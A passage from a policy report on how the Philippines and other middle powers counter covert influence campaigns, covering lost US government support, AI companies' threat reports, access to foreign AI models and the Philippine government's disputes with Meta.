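Building a good test costs far less than building a model. Native speakers made about 49,000 judgements to check SEAHateCheck's main set. If each took half a minute, that work would cost about $7,400 at the $18 an hour Tasawong and colleagues paid their annotators. A Philippine university could afford a similar test of Taglish political comments, and the government could then ask any platform or supplier for its score on that test.

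None of these regional filters detects fake accounts. They classify one message at a time, so they could help a platform remove threats or stop a chatbot from writing them, but they would pass a polite comment from an invented person. They are also built on foreign models, which is a further weakness. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in language models' training data and showed that training on more of it made open-weight models more favorable to Chinese institutions and leaders. The SEA-Guard team chose not to build on existing safety filters because it could not see what policies they had learned, but it started from versions of Qwen and Gemma, whose training data outsiders cannot fully inspect either.

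## How much do they rely on warnings from abroad?

The Philippines depends heavily on foreign organizations to document covert campaigns aimed at Filipinos. OpenAI exposed High Five and the Nine-emdash Line, and Reuters exposed the American vaccine campaign. A Philippine senator was the first to accuse InfinitUs, the Manila marketing firm that ran fake accounts for the Chinese embassy, but Reuters published the details from the firm's contract and work reports. Most of the public proof came from outside the government, although Jonathan Malaya, a former senior official at the National Security Council, told Reuters that Manila was aware of "third-party proxies" who repeated Chinese talking points, which fake accounts then spread.

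Taiwan depends less on warnings from abroad because Doublethink Lab, Taiwan AI Labs and the National Security Bureau all look for influence operations themselves. Even so, Meta found the fake Taiwanese Pages, and two American professors published the GoLaxy documents.

A good tip can partly make up for a weak detector, since it lets analysts search a few suspicious Pages instead of a whole country's social media. The United States government used to provide such tips, and American AI companies now do too.

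### What the United States has closed

In April 2025 the US State Department closed its Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office, which had worked closely with Manila against Chinese campaigns. A Philippine official told Reuters that Manila had contributed to the office's database of Chinese operations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the office of censorship and wasting money. The department had dismissed about 80 of the office's contractors in March, and on 16 April it put the remaining 40 or so employees on paid leave, according to ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals. The department also removed from its website an agreement against foreign disinformation that the office had arranged with about two dozen countries.

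The administration cut most of the other federal bodies that worked on foreign influence. The FBI's task force ended on 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi's first day in office, according to CBS News. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, describes deep cuts at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which lost more than 500 staff, about 30 per cent of its workforce, between January and August 2025. The cybersecurity agency CISA is also retreating from election security, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026), which quotes the New York Times.

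| Body | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| FBI foreign influence task force | Investigated foreign deception and shared findings with state and local officials | Disbanded, February 2025 |
| State Department counter-interference office | Worked with foreign governments, including Manila | Closed, April 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the national intelligence office | Tracked foreign disinformation campaigns | Scaled back from August 2025, with many duties reassigned |
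| CISA's election work | Ran a war room at every federal election from 2018 to 2024 and taught the public about foreign disinformation | Largely absent from the November 2026 midterms |

Of these four, only the State Department office worked mainly with foreigners. The others served American voters, so their decline affects countries like the Philippines or Indonesia indirectly, through findings that Washington no longer publishes. A small foreign ministry has a stronger case for publicly accusing China or Russia when it can cite an American finding. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) notes that, for the first time in nearly a decade, the annual intelligence assessment did not describe foreign threats to American elections.

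Two other cuts bear more directly on Southeast Asia. *America Exposed* (2025), an inventory by the American political reform group Issue One, lists the elimination of cybersecurity assistance programmes run by USAID, the foreign aid agency. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in July 2025 the State Department also fired its top experts on the South China Sea and closed an office focused on Indo-Pacific security. These experts could have quickly judged whether a story about a disputed reef was false.

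Little of this system remains at the end of 2026. According to Just Security, the Foreign Malign Influence Center still exists on paper because the 2019 law that authorised it forbids formal closure until 2028. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* called it the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference. In May 2026 the national intelligence office put two officials in charge of coordinating work on election threats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) describes an administration that has reversed many earlier protections while Russia, China and Iran continue their campaigns. It includes comments on the remaining defences from Jessica Brandt, who directed the Center during the 2024 election cycle.

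The nearest thing to a replacement for the closed State Department office is a cable Rubio sent to embassies in spring 2026. *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* (Uren, 2026) describes how it told them to expose and counter hostile propaganda themselves, with help from AI tools and Community Notes, the X feature that lets users attach corrections to posts. Uren, who had dealt with the office's predecessor, has a low opinion of the plan. Community Notes checks individual claims and does not identify the network behind them, and a network can block a note by making opinion look divided.

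The cable could also cause trouble in Manila. It tells embassies to recruit local influencers and academics to carry American messages, and to coordinate with the Pentagon's psychological operations unit. The military ran the 2020 campaign against Chinese vaccines from a psychological operations centre. Any government whose embassy pays a Filipino influencer is running an influence operation if neither the embassy nor the influencer discloses the payment.

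It is hard to measure how much the Philippines lost in 2025. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the two countries still cooperate against "malign CCP activities". Reuters did not report how many warnings the office had passed to Manila, or what became of the database. The safest conclusion is that Manila lost a partner with staff assigned to the problem and now has only a general assurance of cooperation. Even at its best, the American office was unlikely to warn Filipinos about an American campaign.

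### How an AI company finds an operation

AI companies can see evidence that no government office had, because influence operators type their plans into the companies' products. OpenAI says in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it has published reports on such cases for two and a half years.

Investigators first look for accounts that seem to belong together, based on signs such as the language of the prompts, working hours and the use of VPNs. In one case in OpenAI's February 2026 report, several users wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They prompted in the simplified characters of mainland China, although Hong Kong uses traditional ones, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland.

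Investigators can then search outside the company for material from the prompts. The Chinese law-enforcement user whose Takaichi plan ChatGPT refused also described a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network. This connected the new ChatGPT account to an operation that Meta had attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

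Public posts also link the campaign against Takaichi to the older harassment of dissidents. An X account that used the anti-Takaichi hashtag in November 2025 had previously been active only for a few days in January, when it posted nine replies attacking a Chinese dissident and a human rights group.

Some of these matches are stronger than others. Rybar's tweets matched ChatGPT's output word for word, though OpenAI could not confirm how the texts got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them. The fake obituary for a living dissident was weaker evidence. OpenAI found an X account that had posted an obituary at the right time, but said this did not let it attribute the account to any particular operation.

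This method also depends on work done outside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* credits its early results partly to years of detailed reporting by platforms and independent researchers. The State Department's former counter-propaganda centre funded some research of this kind, including projects on Chinese campaigns. If governments and platforms publish less, AI companies will have fewer past cases to compare with new prompts.

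### Whom the companies warn

OpenAI bans the accounts and then publishes a case study, which usually covers the actor, its behaviour, the content and the impact. It presents these reports as help for "our industry, and wider society". It also shares some information privately. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI gave details of both of its October 2026 cases to "the relevant authorities". These could be American agencies, authorities in Argentina and Bolivia (the countries the Russian operation targeted), or both.

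It is also unclear whether any middle power has a standing arrangement to receive such warnings. A government could have one and good reasons to keep it confidential. An American company would most obviously warn American agencies first, but those agencies may now be worse at passing information on. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry weakened before the midterms.

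Published reports come too late to serve as warnings. The campaign against Takaichi was under way by the end of October 2025, but OpenAI did not report it publicly until 25 February 2026, after she had won a landslide election, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. The case study does not mention whether the company had warned Tokyo earlier. The delay did little harm here because hardly anyone saw the posts. The Iranian operation that placed articles under invented bylines was more successful, and its first known article appeared in July 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI exposed it.

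The reports can also omit the information a defender most needs. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI did not name the dozen or so publications that carried the Iranian articles, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. Naming them might have embarrassed editors who had been deceived, but readers cannot tell from the report whether their newspaper was among them, and other editors cannot learn which outlets' bylines to distrust.

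### Limits of company warnings

The companies choose which cases to investigate and publish, and they have commercial interests in some of the subjects. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese network that campaigned against the building of data centres in the United States, an operation it calls "Data Center Bandwagon". CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI, which has been raising money for American data centres, is "not a neutral party". It added that the company had not claimed that foreign propaganda was driving public opposition, and had rated the campaigns One and Two on the Breakout Scale. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that independent researchers had found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort beyond OpenAI's findings. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the company may give American data centres more attention than it would give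 a Philippine election.

Outsiders can check only part of an attribution. They can search for the hashtags and posts that a report names, as Philstar's reporters did with the Nine-emdash Line, but they can't read the prompts or see the account records. A government that summons an ambassador over such a report is relying on a private company's judgement, as the ambassador can point out. It helps when a report states its confidence level and names its evidence, as OpenAI's often do. In the Dark Clark case, OpenAI named no specific actor but said the evidence suggested links to a Russian organisation called Politology, or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations.

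The most serious limit is that an operator who runs an open-weight model privately sends no prompts to any company. Axios reported that the campaign against Takaichi probably went ahead using locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI's February report is more cautious, and the company could not confirm the user's account of which models the teams had tried. If the officials had been more disciplined and not polished their reports in ChatGPT, OpenAI would have seen nothing.

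### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

Defenders also use foreign models to translate posts, sort comments and judge texts in local languages. In June 2026 they learned that the US government could cut off their access overnight.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The department cited a possible way round the models' safeguards against hacking, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, from everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has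 taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the withdrawal early the next day.

The department first authorised release to certain trusted partners, then lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the company still had not learned why it had faced the restrictions. Lawfare reported in June that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and described a suspicion that the order was part of a campaign to punish Anthropic. Foreign customers could not have predicted such a decision from the models' technical features.

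The rules have not become clearer since then. A June executive order created a review of up to 30 days before certain advanced models are released. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the review as voluntary on paper. In July, a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases. By mid-October the government had still not published its framework. One of the unknowns listed in Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

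The June order probably did little damage to defences against influence operations. It covered two models from one company, and rivals' models stayed available. Grouping accounts by behaviour does not need a frontier model, and o3, a model from 2025, already judged hateful Tagalog posts fairly well. But a team that relied on Fable 5 alone to monitor an election that month would have been in real difficulty. A ministry can use the best foreign model, but it should test a replacement before it needs one.

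### Formal sharing agreements

A written agreement with OpenAI, Meta or Google could name a contact on each side, set a deadline for urgent warnings and specify their contents, such as account names, web domains, hashtags and a confidence level. It would cost very little and address both the delay and the missing details.

The state would have evidence to offer in return. OpenAI often cannot tell who pays for an operation, while the Philippine Senate had a copy of the embassy's cheque to InfinitUs. Bank records and local witnesses could fill gaps in a company's findings.

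The main objection is that a government might ignore or misuse the information. High Five praised President Marcos and mocked his vice-president. The president's office might have ignored a warning about it, while a warning about an opposition network might have led to a police visit. It would be safer to send warnings to an election commission or another body that the opposition trusts, and to require that body to publish each case after a fixed period. Companies would also need to withhold the private data of users who are not part of an operation.

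Sharing agreements cannot help a company detect an operator who uses a private model, and they can lapse, as the State Department's agreement with two dozen countries did. A government that signs with several companies, and with Japan or Australia as well as the United States, loses less when one partner withdraws. Sharing agreements are still the best value of the four remedies, because they supply evidence from inside the companies, the one thing a middle power cannot produce alone.

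### Access deals with AI companies

A government could instead negotiate guaranteed use of the strongest models. The benefit is clearest in small languages such as Tagalog, where weaker models fall far behind the strongest. A deal could also include early access, so that local experts could test a model's Tagalog or Javanese before an election.

A contract with Anthropic would not have protected a foreign ministry in June, when the company itself needed a licence. Trusted partners got access back early, so a state could ask Washington to put it on a list of trusted partners. Its access would then depend on diplomatic relations, and it might hesitate to expose an American operation for fear of losing access.

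Access deals also create a privacy risk. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic typically host their best models on servers in the United States. An agency that used them to examine suspicious accounts would send its citizens' posts, and its own suspicions about them, to another country. Access deals make sense for translation and for studying public posts, but are poorly suited to sensitive investigations.

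### Open-weight models for defence

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Once an agency has downloaded a model, no foreign company or government can switch it off, and the evidence stays on the agency's own computers. American policy currently favours them too. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that open models from American companies are exempt from the pre-release tests.

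These models are weaker than the best closed ones, though local training narrows the gap, as the SEA-LION model's improvement in Tagalog showed. They require computers and engineers that a provincial election office won't have, so one national team would probably have to run them for everyone. They can also carry their developers' biases. The exemption covers testing before release, so it does not guarantee that American companies will keep publishing new models. An agency could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but the model would become outdated.

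Downloadable models give defenders continuity but no advantage over operators, who can download the same ones. A model a year behind the frontier is good enough for sorting posts, drafting translations for a human to check and grouping messages by meaning, and a middle power should have one running before it needs it.

### A national model

The June order strengthened the argument for building a model at home. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) described shockwaves through the technology industry in Canada. A government that trains its own model can choose the data, include minority languages that foreign companies neglect and keep it running whatever Washington decides. France and Canada already have companies that train language models, so they could do this more cheaply than the Philippines.

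A national model does little to defend against influence operations that an adapted open-weight model does not. It would cost far more and probably lag behind the frontier. Even Singapore builds SEA-LION on foreign open-weight models. Training a model from scratch would end that dependence on foreign developers, but the country would still need foreign chips.

A national model would also not provide warnings. OpenAI discovers influence operations because operators all over the world use ChatGPT. A Chinese or Russian operator has no reason to use a Philippine government model, so its logs would contain little about foreign campaigns. Some countries may want their own model for schools, public services or industry, and a ministry could then use it for monitoring at little extra cost. A country that wants only to defend its elections would do better to spend the money on analysts, labelled examples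 in local languages and a tested copy of someone else's model.

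## What can a government make a foreign platform do?

A mid-sized state can usually get a foreign platform to take down particular posts, name a contact person and hand over user data in a criminal case. Getting the platform to search for covert campaigns and report what it finds is much harder. In August 2026 the Philippine government considered banning Facebook and obtained promises about child safety, scams and deepfakes. Its April demands about disinformation had produced much less.

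### The Philippine dispute with Meta

In May 2025 the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology praised Meta for removing election disinformation, in some cases within an hour, according to Context.ph's *Meta speeds up disinfo takedowns in PH*. In July the department's secretary, Henry Aguda, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about AI-made videos attacking officials, false news of lockdowns and online scams. WalasTech's *Clean Up or Go Offline* (2025) reports that the department was considering suspending Facebook. In September, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Gov’t warns Filipinos may face Facebook holiday if harmful posts persist*, an official at the government's Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center told Filipinos to prepare for a "holiday" from platforms that did not comply, but Facebook stayed online.

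The government made its most detailed demands about disinformation in April 2026, during a global fuel crisis. In a letter dated 10 April, Aguda and the presidential communications secretary, Dave Gomez, gave Zuckerberg 48 hours to confirm receipt and seven days to produce a plan. They wanted Meta to detect "high-risk" disinformation and coordinated bots earlier, and to remove posts the government flagged more quickly. They also asked for a senior contact available at all hours, enforceable response times and regular reports on Meta's actions in the country. GMA News' *Gov’t 'requires' Meta to crack down on fake news* (2026) lists the material they had in mind, including false claims about the president's health, rumours of fuel shortages, attacks on confidence in banks, and coordinated inauthentic behaviour aimed at the government and its officials.

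Meta replied a week later by describing its existing arrangements. It said more agencies had direct access to its reporting channel in the Philippines than in any other country, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Meta tells Philippine gov’t it has 40,000 people and $30B fighting misinformation* (2026). Meta's staff check a flagged post against the company's own rules and, if it breaks none, consider local law and then international human rights standards. DICT wanted "specific, time-bound actions" and called the reply insufficient, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT says Meta response on fake news ‘insufficient,’ seeks firm commitments* (2026).

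Then a school shooting moved the argument to child safety. On 18 August 2026, two students died in an attack at Ateneo de Zamboanga University, and a video of it appeared on Facebook. Officials arranged talks with Meta and again complained that the company was hard to reach because it had no full office in the Philippines. The cybercrime centre said it was considering recommending a ban on Facebook. On 25 August, the president's press officer, Claire Castro, said the administration was open to a ban if studies supported it. She cited both violence and fake news as grounds (Esguerra, 2026, *Palace open to social media, gaming curbs over fake news, violence*).

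Two days later, a Philippine delegation met Meta's regional policy staff in Singapore, and Castro said in Manila that no ban was under way. Philippine Canadian Inquirer's *Palace says no Facebook ban for now as Meta continues cooperation* (2026) reports that she described Facebook as responsive to requests to remove violent content, misinformation and disinformation. She cited DICT and the cybercrime centre, both of which had been complaining.

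Most of what Meta agreed to in Singapore concerned children and violence. It accepted a joint working group and a named contact, and it promised user data in child abuse cases once the National Bureau of Investigation issues a subpoena. Pechay's *Meta sharing socmed data to help PH probe threats* reports that the two sides also discussed letting people enrol so that Meta could find and remove deepfakes of them. The official statement mentioned disinformation only as one of several online threats to young people, judging by MLex's summary in *Philippines, Meta agree to deepen cooperation on child online safety* (2026).

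| Philippine demand | Main concern | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable deadlines for posts the government flags | Disinformation | Described its existing channels |
| Earlier detection of coordinated accounts | Disinformation | Restated its existing policy |
| Regular reports on enforcement in the Philippines | Disinformation | Pointed to its existing transparency reports |
| A named contact | Both | Agreed in August |
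| Faster action on violent and abusive posts | Violence and child safety | Agreed to a joint working group |
| User data for investigators | Child abuse and threats to life | Agreed, subject to subpoena and local law |
| Removal of deepfakes | Both | Agreed to work on an enrolment scheme |
| A full office in the Philippines | Both | No commitment announced |

Progress since then has been slow. In September Aguda told a House committee that Meta would send a team to study using the national ID system for age checks. Later that month the House deferred DICT's proposed 2027 budget of ₱19.49 billion. Deputy Speaker Janette Garin said most lawmakers thought the department lacked courage and teeth, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House holds DICT budget over weak response to online harms* (2026). On 24 November the department, now under a new secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding with Meta.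 Its main aims, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, Meta sign online safety deal after months of talks* (2026), are cooperation against online scams, AI-generated deepfakes and child exploitation, and do not include disinformation, the subject of April's letter.

Memoranda of this kind normally create no legal duties. Senate President Sherwin Gatchalian said in August that the Philippines had no law that made it easy to hold platforms to account for harmful content. Manila could only threaten a ban. American states could use statutes and courts against Meta, which agreed that month to pay $18 billion to settle their lawsuit over its effects on children.

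### Where bargaining power comes from

Losing the Philippine market would cost Meta only a small share of its revenue, even though Facebook had 95.8 million users there in late 2025, about 82 per cent of the population. In the final quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published revenue per user by region, it earned about $68 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada and $5.52 in Asia and the Pacific. At the Asia-Pacific rate, Filipino users would be worth roughly $2 billion a year, between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's revenue. The true figure is probably lower, since the regional average includes Japan and Australia.

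A concession to one country can also cost Meta far more than that market is worth. Aguda told lawmakers that the company worried about the national ID proposal because it might have to do the same in about 170 countries, according to Inquirer's *Meta to study PH national ID integration with its platforms*. A mid-sized state is therefore more likely to succeed when it asks for something Meta already provides elsewhere, such as a contact person or data on subpoena, than when it asks for something new, such as enforceable deadlines for political posts in Taglish.

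Local staff and assets help a government because its courts can fine or summon them. Meta has run its moderation for Southeast Asia from Singapore since 2018, according to WalasTech. Its regional headquarters is there too, so Singapore's ministers can meet the company at home, while Philippine officials had to fly there. Meta has a policy team in the Philippines, so the dispute over an office is really about whether that team has the authority to make decisions.

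A state can pressure a platform by restricting its advertising, without cutting off its users. In 2020, Turkey passed a law requiring large platforms to appoint a local representative. Platforms that refused faced fines, then a ban on local advertising, and finally a slowdown that would make the service barely usable. Twitter gave in two months after the advertising ban began in January 2021. Graduated penalties like these are a more credible threat than the Philippine approach, which had almost no options between a stern letter and a total ban. Turkey also used its power over platforms against government critics, so its law is a poor model in other respects.

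The threat to block works best against small services that few voters need to run a business or call their relatives. MLex reported that the Philippine cybercrime centre temporarily blocked the violent online game GoreBox in June 2026 after a school shooting, although officials had found no direct connection between the game and the shooting. The game later left the country in what the Department of Information and Communications Technology called a mutual decision. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot built into X, over sexualised images of real people. Both restored it within weeks, after the company promised safeguards.

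### What weakens a threat to block

Facebook is different because about 80 per cent of Philippine social media users are on it. Aguda himself called it vital for connection and commerce. Nine in ten Filipinos with internet access get news there, according to a Pulse Asia survey cited in the Foundation for Media Alternatives' *Digital Rights Round-up (August 1 to 31, 2026)* (2026). A ban would hurt small sellers and families at once, while Meta would lose perhaps 1 per cent of its income.

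In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with it. Four days later young Nepalis, already angry about corruption, marched on parliament, and police killed at least 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

The state may also depend on the company for more than social media. According to RTVM (2024), the presidential broadcaster, Meta led the private consortium in the Philippines' National Fiber Backbone. And a company can withdraw part of its service to resist a law. Meta stopped carrying news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 to avoid paying publishers, and Canadians lost a source of reliable information.

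The United States protects its companies too. In July 2025 it raised tariffs on Brazilian goods, partly because of Brazilian judges' orders to American platforms, and imposed sanctions on the judge who issued many of those orders. It lifted the sanctions that December. In an October 2025 trade agreement, Malaysia promised not to make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. The Philippines is vulnerable to the same pressure because it exports heavily to the United States and plans to host Pax Silica, an American-led hub for making AI hardware. The Palace said it dropped the ban because Meta cooperated, so American pressure may have played no part in August.

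Blocks are also easy to get around, especially for influence operators. Many of them already use VPNs, and they can move to another platform within hours. Banning Facebook in the Philippines would cut off their audience there, but only by shutting out genuine users and local fact-checkers and removing much of the evidence of the operations.

### Licences, orders and a suspension

Malaysia has tried licensing platforms to avoid having to choose between asking and blocking. Since January 2025, a social media or messaging service with at least eight million Malaysian users has needed a licence. By the deadline, TikTok and WeChat had licences and Meta had begun to apply. X said it had too few users, and Google questioned whether the rule fitted YouTube. The government then changed the rule so that, from January 2026, services over the threshold count as licensed whether or not they apply. The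 change ended the dispute over licence applications, but the companies did not change their behaviour.

Malaysia's Online Safety Act took effect at the same time. It requires licensed platforms to reduce harmful content and allows fines of up to RM10 million, about $2 million. The harms it covers include child abuse material, financial fraud, harassment and incitement to violence. It does not cover coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so it does little directly against covert influence.

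Indonesia enforces its platform rules by blocking services that don't comply. Under a 2020 regulation, online services must register with the government and remove prohibited content within 24 hours of a request, or within four hours in urgent cases. Google, Meta and TikTok registered in July 2022 as the deadline approached. The government blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the gaming service Steam, which had not registered, and restored most of them within days. The blocks angered the public, particularly freelancers whose money was in PayPal. The episode shows that a market of Indonesia's size can make large platforms register, though registration is a small burden for them.

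Singapore issues specific orders with deadlines. Under its 2019 law on online falsehoods, ministers can require a platform to attach a correction to a post or block a page, and Facebook has done both while objecting in public. In September 2025 the police used another law to order Meta to act against scam advertisements that impersonated officials or face a fine of up to S$1 million. These orders work partly because they are narrow enough for both sides to tell whether the company has obeyed. Singapore's interference law adds powers over foreign campaigns.

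The clearest test of a full block came in Brazil. X refused court orders to suspend accounts, many of them belonging to supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 after a judge threatened its representative with arrest. On 30 August, Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes suspended X nationwide because it had no legal representative there. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk controls along with X, and threatened people who reached X through a VPN with fines of 50,000 reais a day.

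X gave in and appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines. Moraes restored the service on 8 October, after 39 days. During the suspension, demand for VPNs jumped, and a change in X's network routing briefly brought the site back for many users in September. But more than two million people joined its rival Bluesky in the first days, which probably worried X more than the fines.

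Few middle powers could copy Brazil's ban on X. X had about 22 million users in Brazil, roughly a tenth of the population, and Brazilians could argue about politics elsewhere, whereas a Philippine ban on Facebook would affect four people in five. Brazil also had an independent court with existing powers, local bank accounts to freeze and a specific order that X had disobeyed. The dispute concerned Brazilian accounts, so it is weak evidence of how a platform would respond to an order to look for foreign ones.

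The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to what April's letter from Manila asked for. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, undergo outside audits and publish reports, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the European Commission did not fine X until December 2025, two years after opening its case. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the law, from entering the country. With 450 million consumers, the EU can withstand such pressure more easily than a single Southeast Asian state could, which is one reason Manila now wants rules for the whole of ASEAN (Sarabia 2026, *DICT to push ASEAN-wide rules holding Big Tech accountable*).

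### How quickly platforms comply

Published figures are scarce, and they measure different things.

| Place and period | What happened | Speed or rate | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, May 2025 | Meta removed some election disinformation | Within an hour at best | Philippine government |
| Philippines, May 2025 | Other major platforms reviewed and removed flagged posts | 24 to 48 hours, as a target | Philippine government |
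| Philippines, August 2026 | Livestream of the Zamboanga shooting stayed on Facebook | About 14 minutes | Press reports |
| Malaysia, first half of 2023 | TikTok removed or restricted items the government reported | 815 of 890, or 92 per cent | TikTok |
| EU, 2022 | Platforms reviewed reported hate speech within a day | 64 per cent | European Commission |

The 14-minute figure for Zamboanga is uncertain. According to Pechay, the stream ran for five minutes before the cybercrime centre flagged it, and Meta removed it about four minutes later, for a total of about nine minutes. Either way, Meta acted quickly once an agency had flagged the stream. For influence operations, the delay that matters is the time before anyone notices the network.

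Speed also seems to depend on who complains. When senators questioned Meta in February 2026 about a deepfake of the president, DICT said the company had removed it promptly after the department reported it. At the same hearing, a senator complained that a post falsely attributed to a senator was still up after repeated reports, and Meta responded by pointing to the standard reporting form, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Senate Committee on Public Information and Mass Media inquiry into Meta* (2026).

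A high compliance rate may mean that a government's requests are well founded or that the platform doesn't contest them. Outsiders would need a full list of the requests to tell the difference, and no Southeast Asian government publishes one.

### What the platforms changed by themselves

While governments were pressing for more moderation, the largest American platforms were cutting back. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, as X does. It also loosened its worldwide hate speech rules on subjects such as immigration. Posts like those Indonesian buzzers wrote about Rohingya refugees are now less likely to break the rules.

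Meta's fact-checking programme was still running in the Philippines in mid-2026. Meta's April letter cited its work with certified fact-checkers, and in July its fact-checking badge appeared on a page by VERA Files, a Philippine newsroom. The page, *Claire Castro did NOT say vloggers need permit to help others* (2026), corrected a false quotation of the president's press officer. But in late 2025 Meta asked its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, how to decide where to extend Community Notes next, so Philippine newsrooms should not count on the fact-checking programme, or the income from it, lasting.

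Fact-checking has never led to many removals. Meta deletes misinformation only if it risks physical harm, endangers health or interferes with voting or a census, as an election-law group noted in a comment published by the Oversight Board (2025) about a manipulated video of a supposed rally for former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Meta labels other political falsehoods and reduces their distribution. According to the Oversight Board, the news agency AFP checked more than 30 false or misleading claims about Duterte's arrest, and a similar video that passed off a Catholic procession as a rally drew over three million views. Much of what Philippine officials call slowness is therefore Meta applying its rules, and a faster contact person will not change the outcome for a post that those rules allow.

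Meta still removes fake networks based on how they behave, including in Asia. In May 2025 it told DICT that it had removed thousands of fake accounts and pages, some run from outside the Philippines, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT wants faster takedown of fake news, disinformation on Facebook*. Late that year it removed the network of fake Taiwanese Pages. However, its definition of a foreign network would exclude a Manila agency that works for an embassy.

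Other companies vary in what they disclose. Google publishes regular bulletins on the influence operations it removes, and in the second quarter of 2025 it closed more than 7,700 YouTube channels that it linked to China. Twitter used to release archives of state-linked accounts for researchers, but stopped after Musk bought it in 2022. A middle power could reasonably ask every platform to publish bulletins like Google's, broken down by target country. This would take the companies little work and would not pressure them to delete anyone's posts.

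### Removing critics as well as fakes

A government that can make a platform delete foreign propaganda can use the same channel against its opponents. The Philippine letter of April 2026 gives some reason to worry about this, because two of its categories, rumours about the president's health and coordinated campaigns against officials, protect the government and don't require foreign involvement. High Five, which supported the president, would probably have fallen outside the letter's wording.

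Human rights groups object to giving such demands legal force. Human Rights Watch's *Philippines false information bill open to abuse* (2026) warns that the government could use House Bill 9465 to silence free expression. The bill would also impose duties on platforms. Pressure can also work without a law. In August 2026 a Philippine telecom company decided to block dozens of websites that it said hosted footage of school shootings, and a digital rights advocate worried about companies taking over government functions.

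Castro replied that the government distinguishes fake news from opinion, that critics face no ban under Marcos, and that the concern is the deliberate spread of falsehoods. Malaysia's government gave a similar answer in 2023, when Meta reported restricting about 3,100 posts and pages in the country over six months, six times as many as in the previous six months. Ministers denied stifling dissent and said they were protecting users from harm.

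Indonesia's demand for TikTok data shows how hard it can be to separate law enforcement from surveillance of protesters. In October 2025 the government suspended TikTok's registration because the company would not hand over full data on livestreams during that August's protests. Officials said they were investigating accounts that used the broadcasts to make money from online gambling. That may have been true, but the same data could also help identify who had filmed the protests. TikTok supplied data within a day, and the government lifted the suspension.

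Companies can make mistakes even when no government is involved. Meta unpublished two Facebook pages of France Castro, an opposition lawmaker, while she was running for the Philippine Senate in early 2025, according to the Inquirer's *Party list group eyes raps vs Meta for censorship*. No public evidence shows that officials asked Meta to do this. A candidate whose pages are removed needs a quick appeal to someone who understands the country, so a competent local office could protect the government's critics as well as help the state.

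Meta's human rights review gives Filipinos some protection against improper requests, but only if the company is willing to refuse them, and the Malaysian figures suggest that platforms often comply. A safer arrangement would keep the fast channel for violence, child abuse and threats to life, where few people dispute what should come down. Requests about political posts could go through a court or an election body, and the government could publish each one. For covert networks, the state could ask the platform to investigate how the accounts behave, without telling it which opinions to remove.

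## What have parliamentary and public inquiries found?

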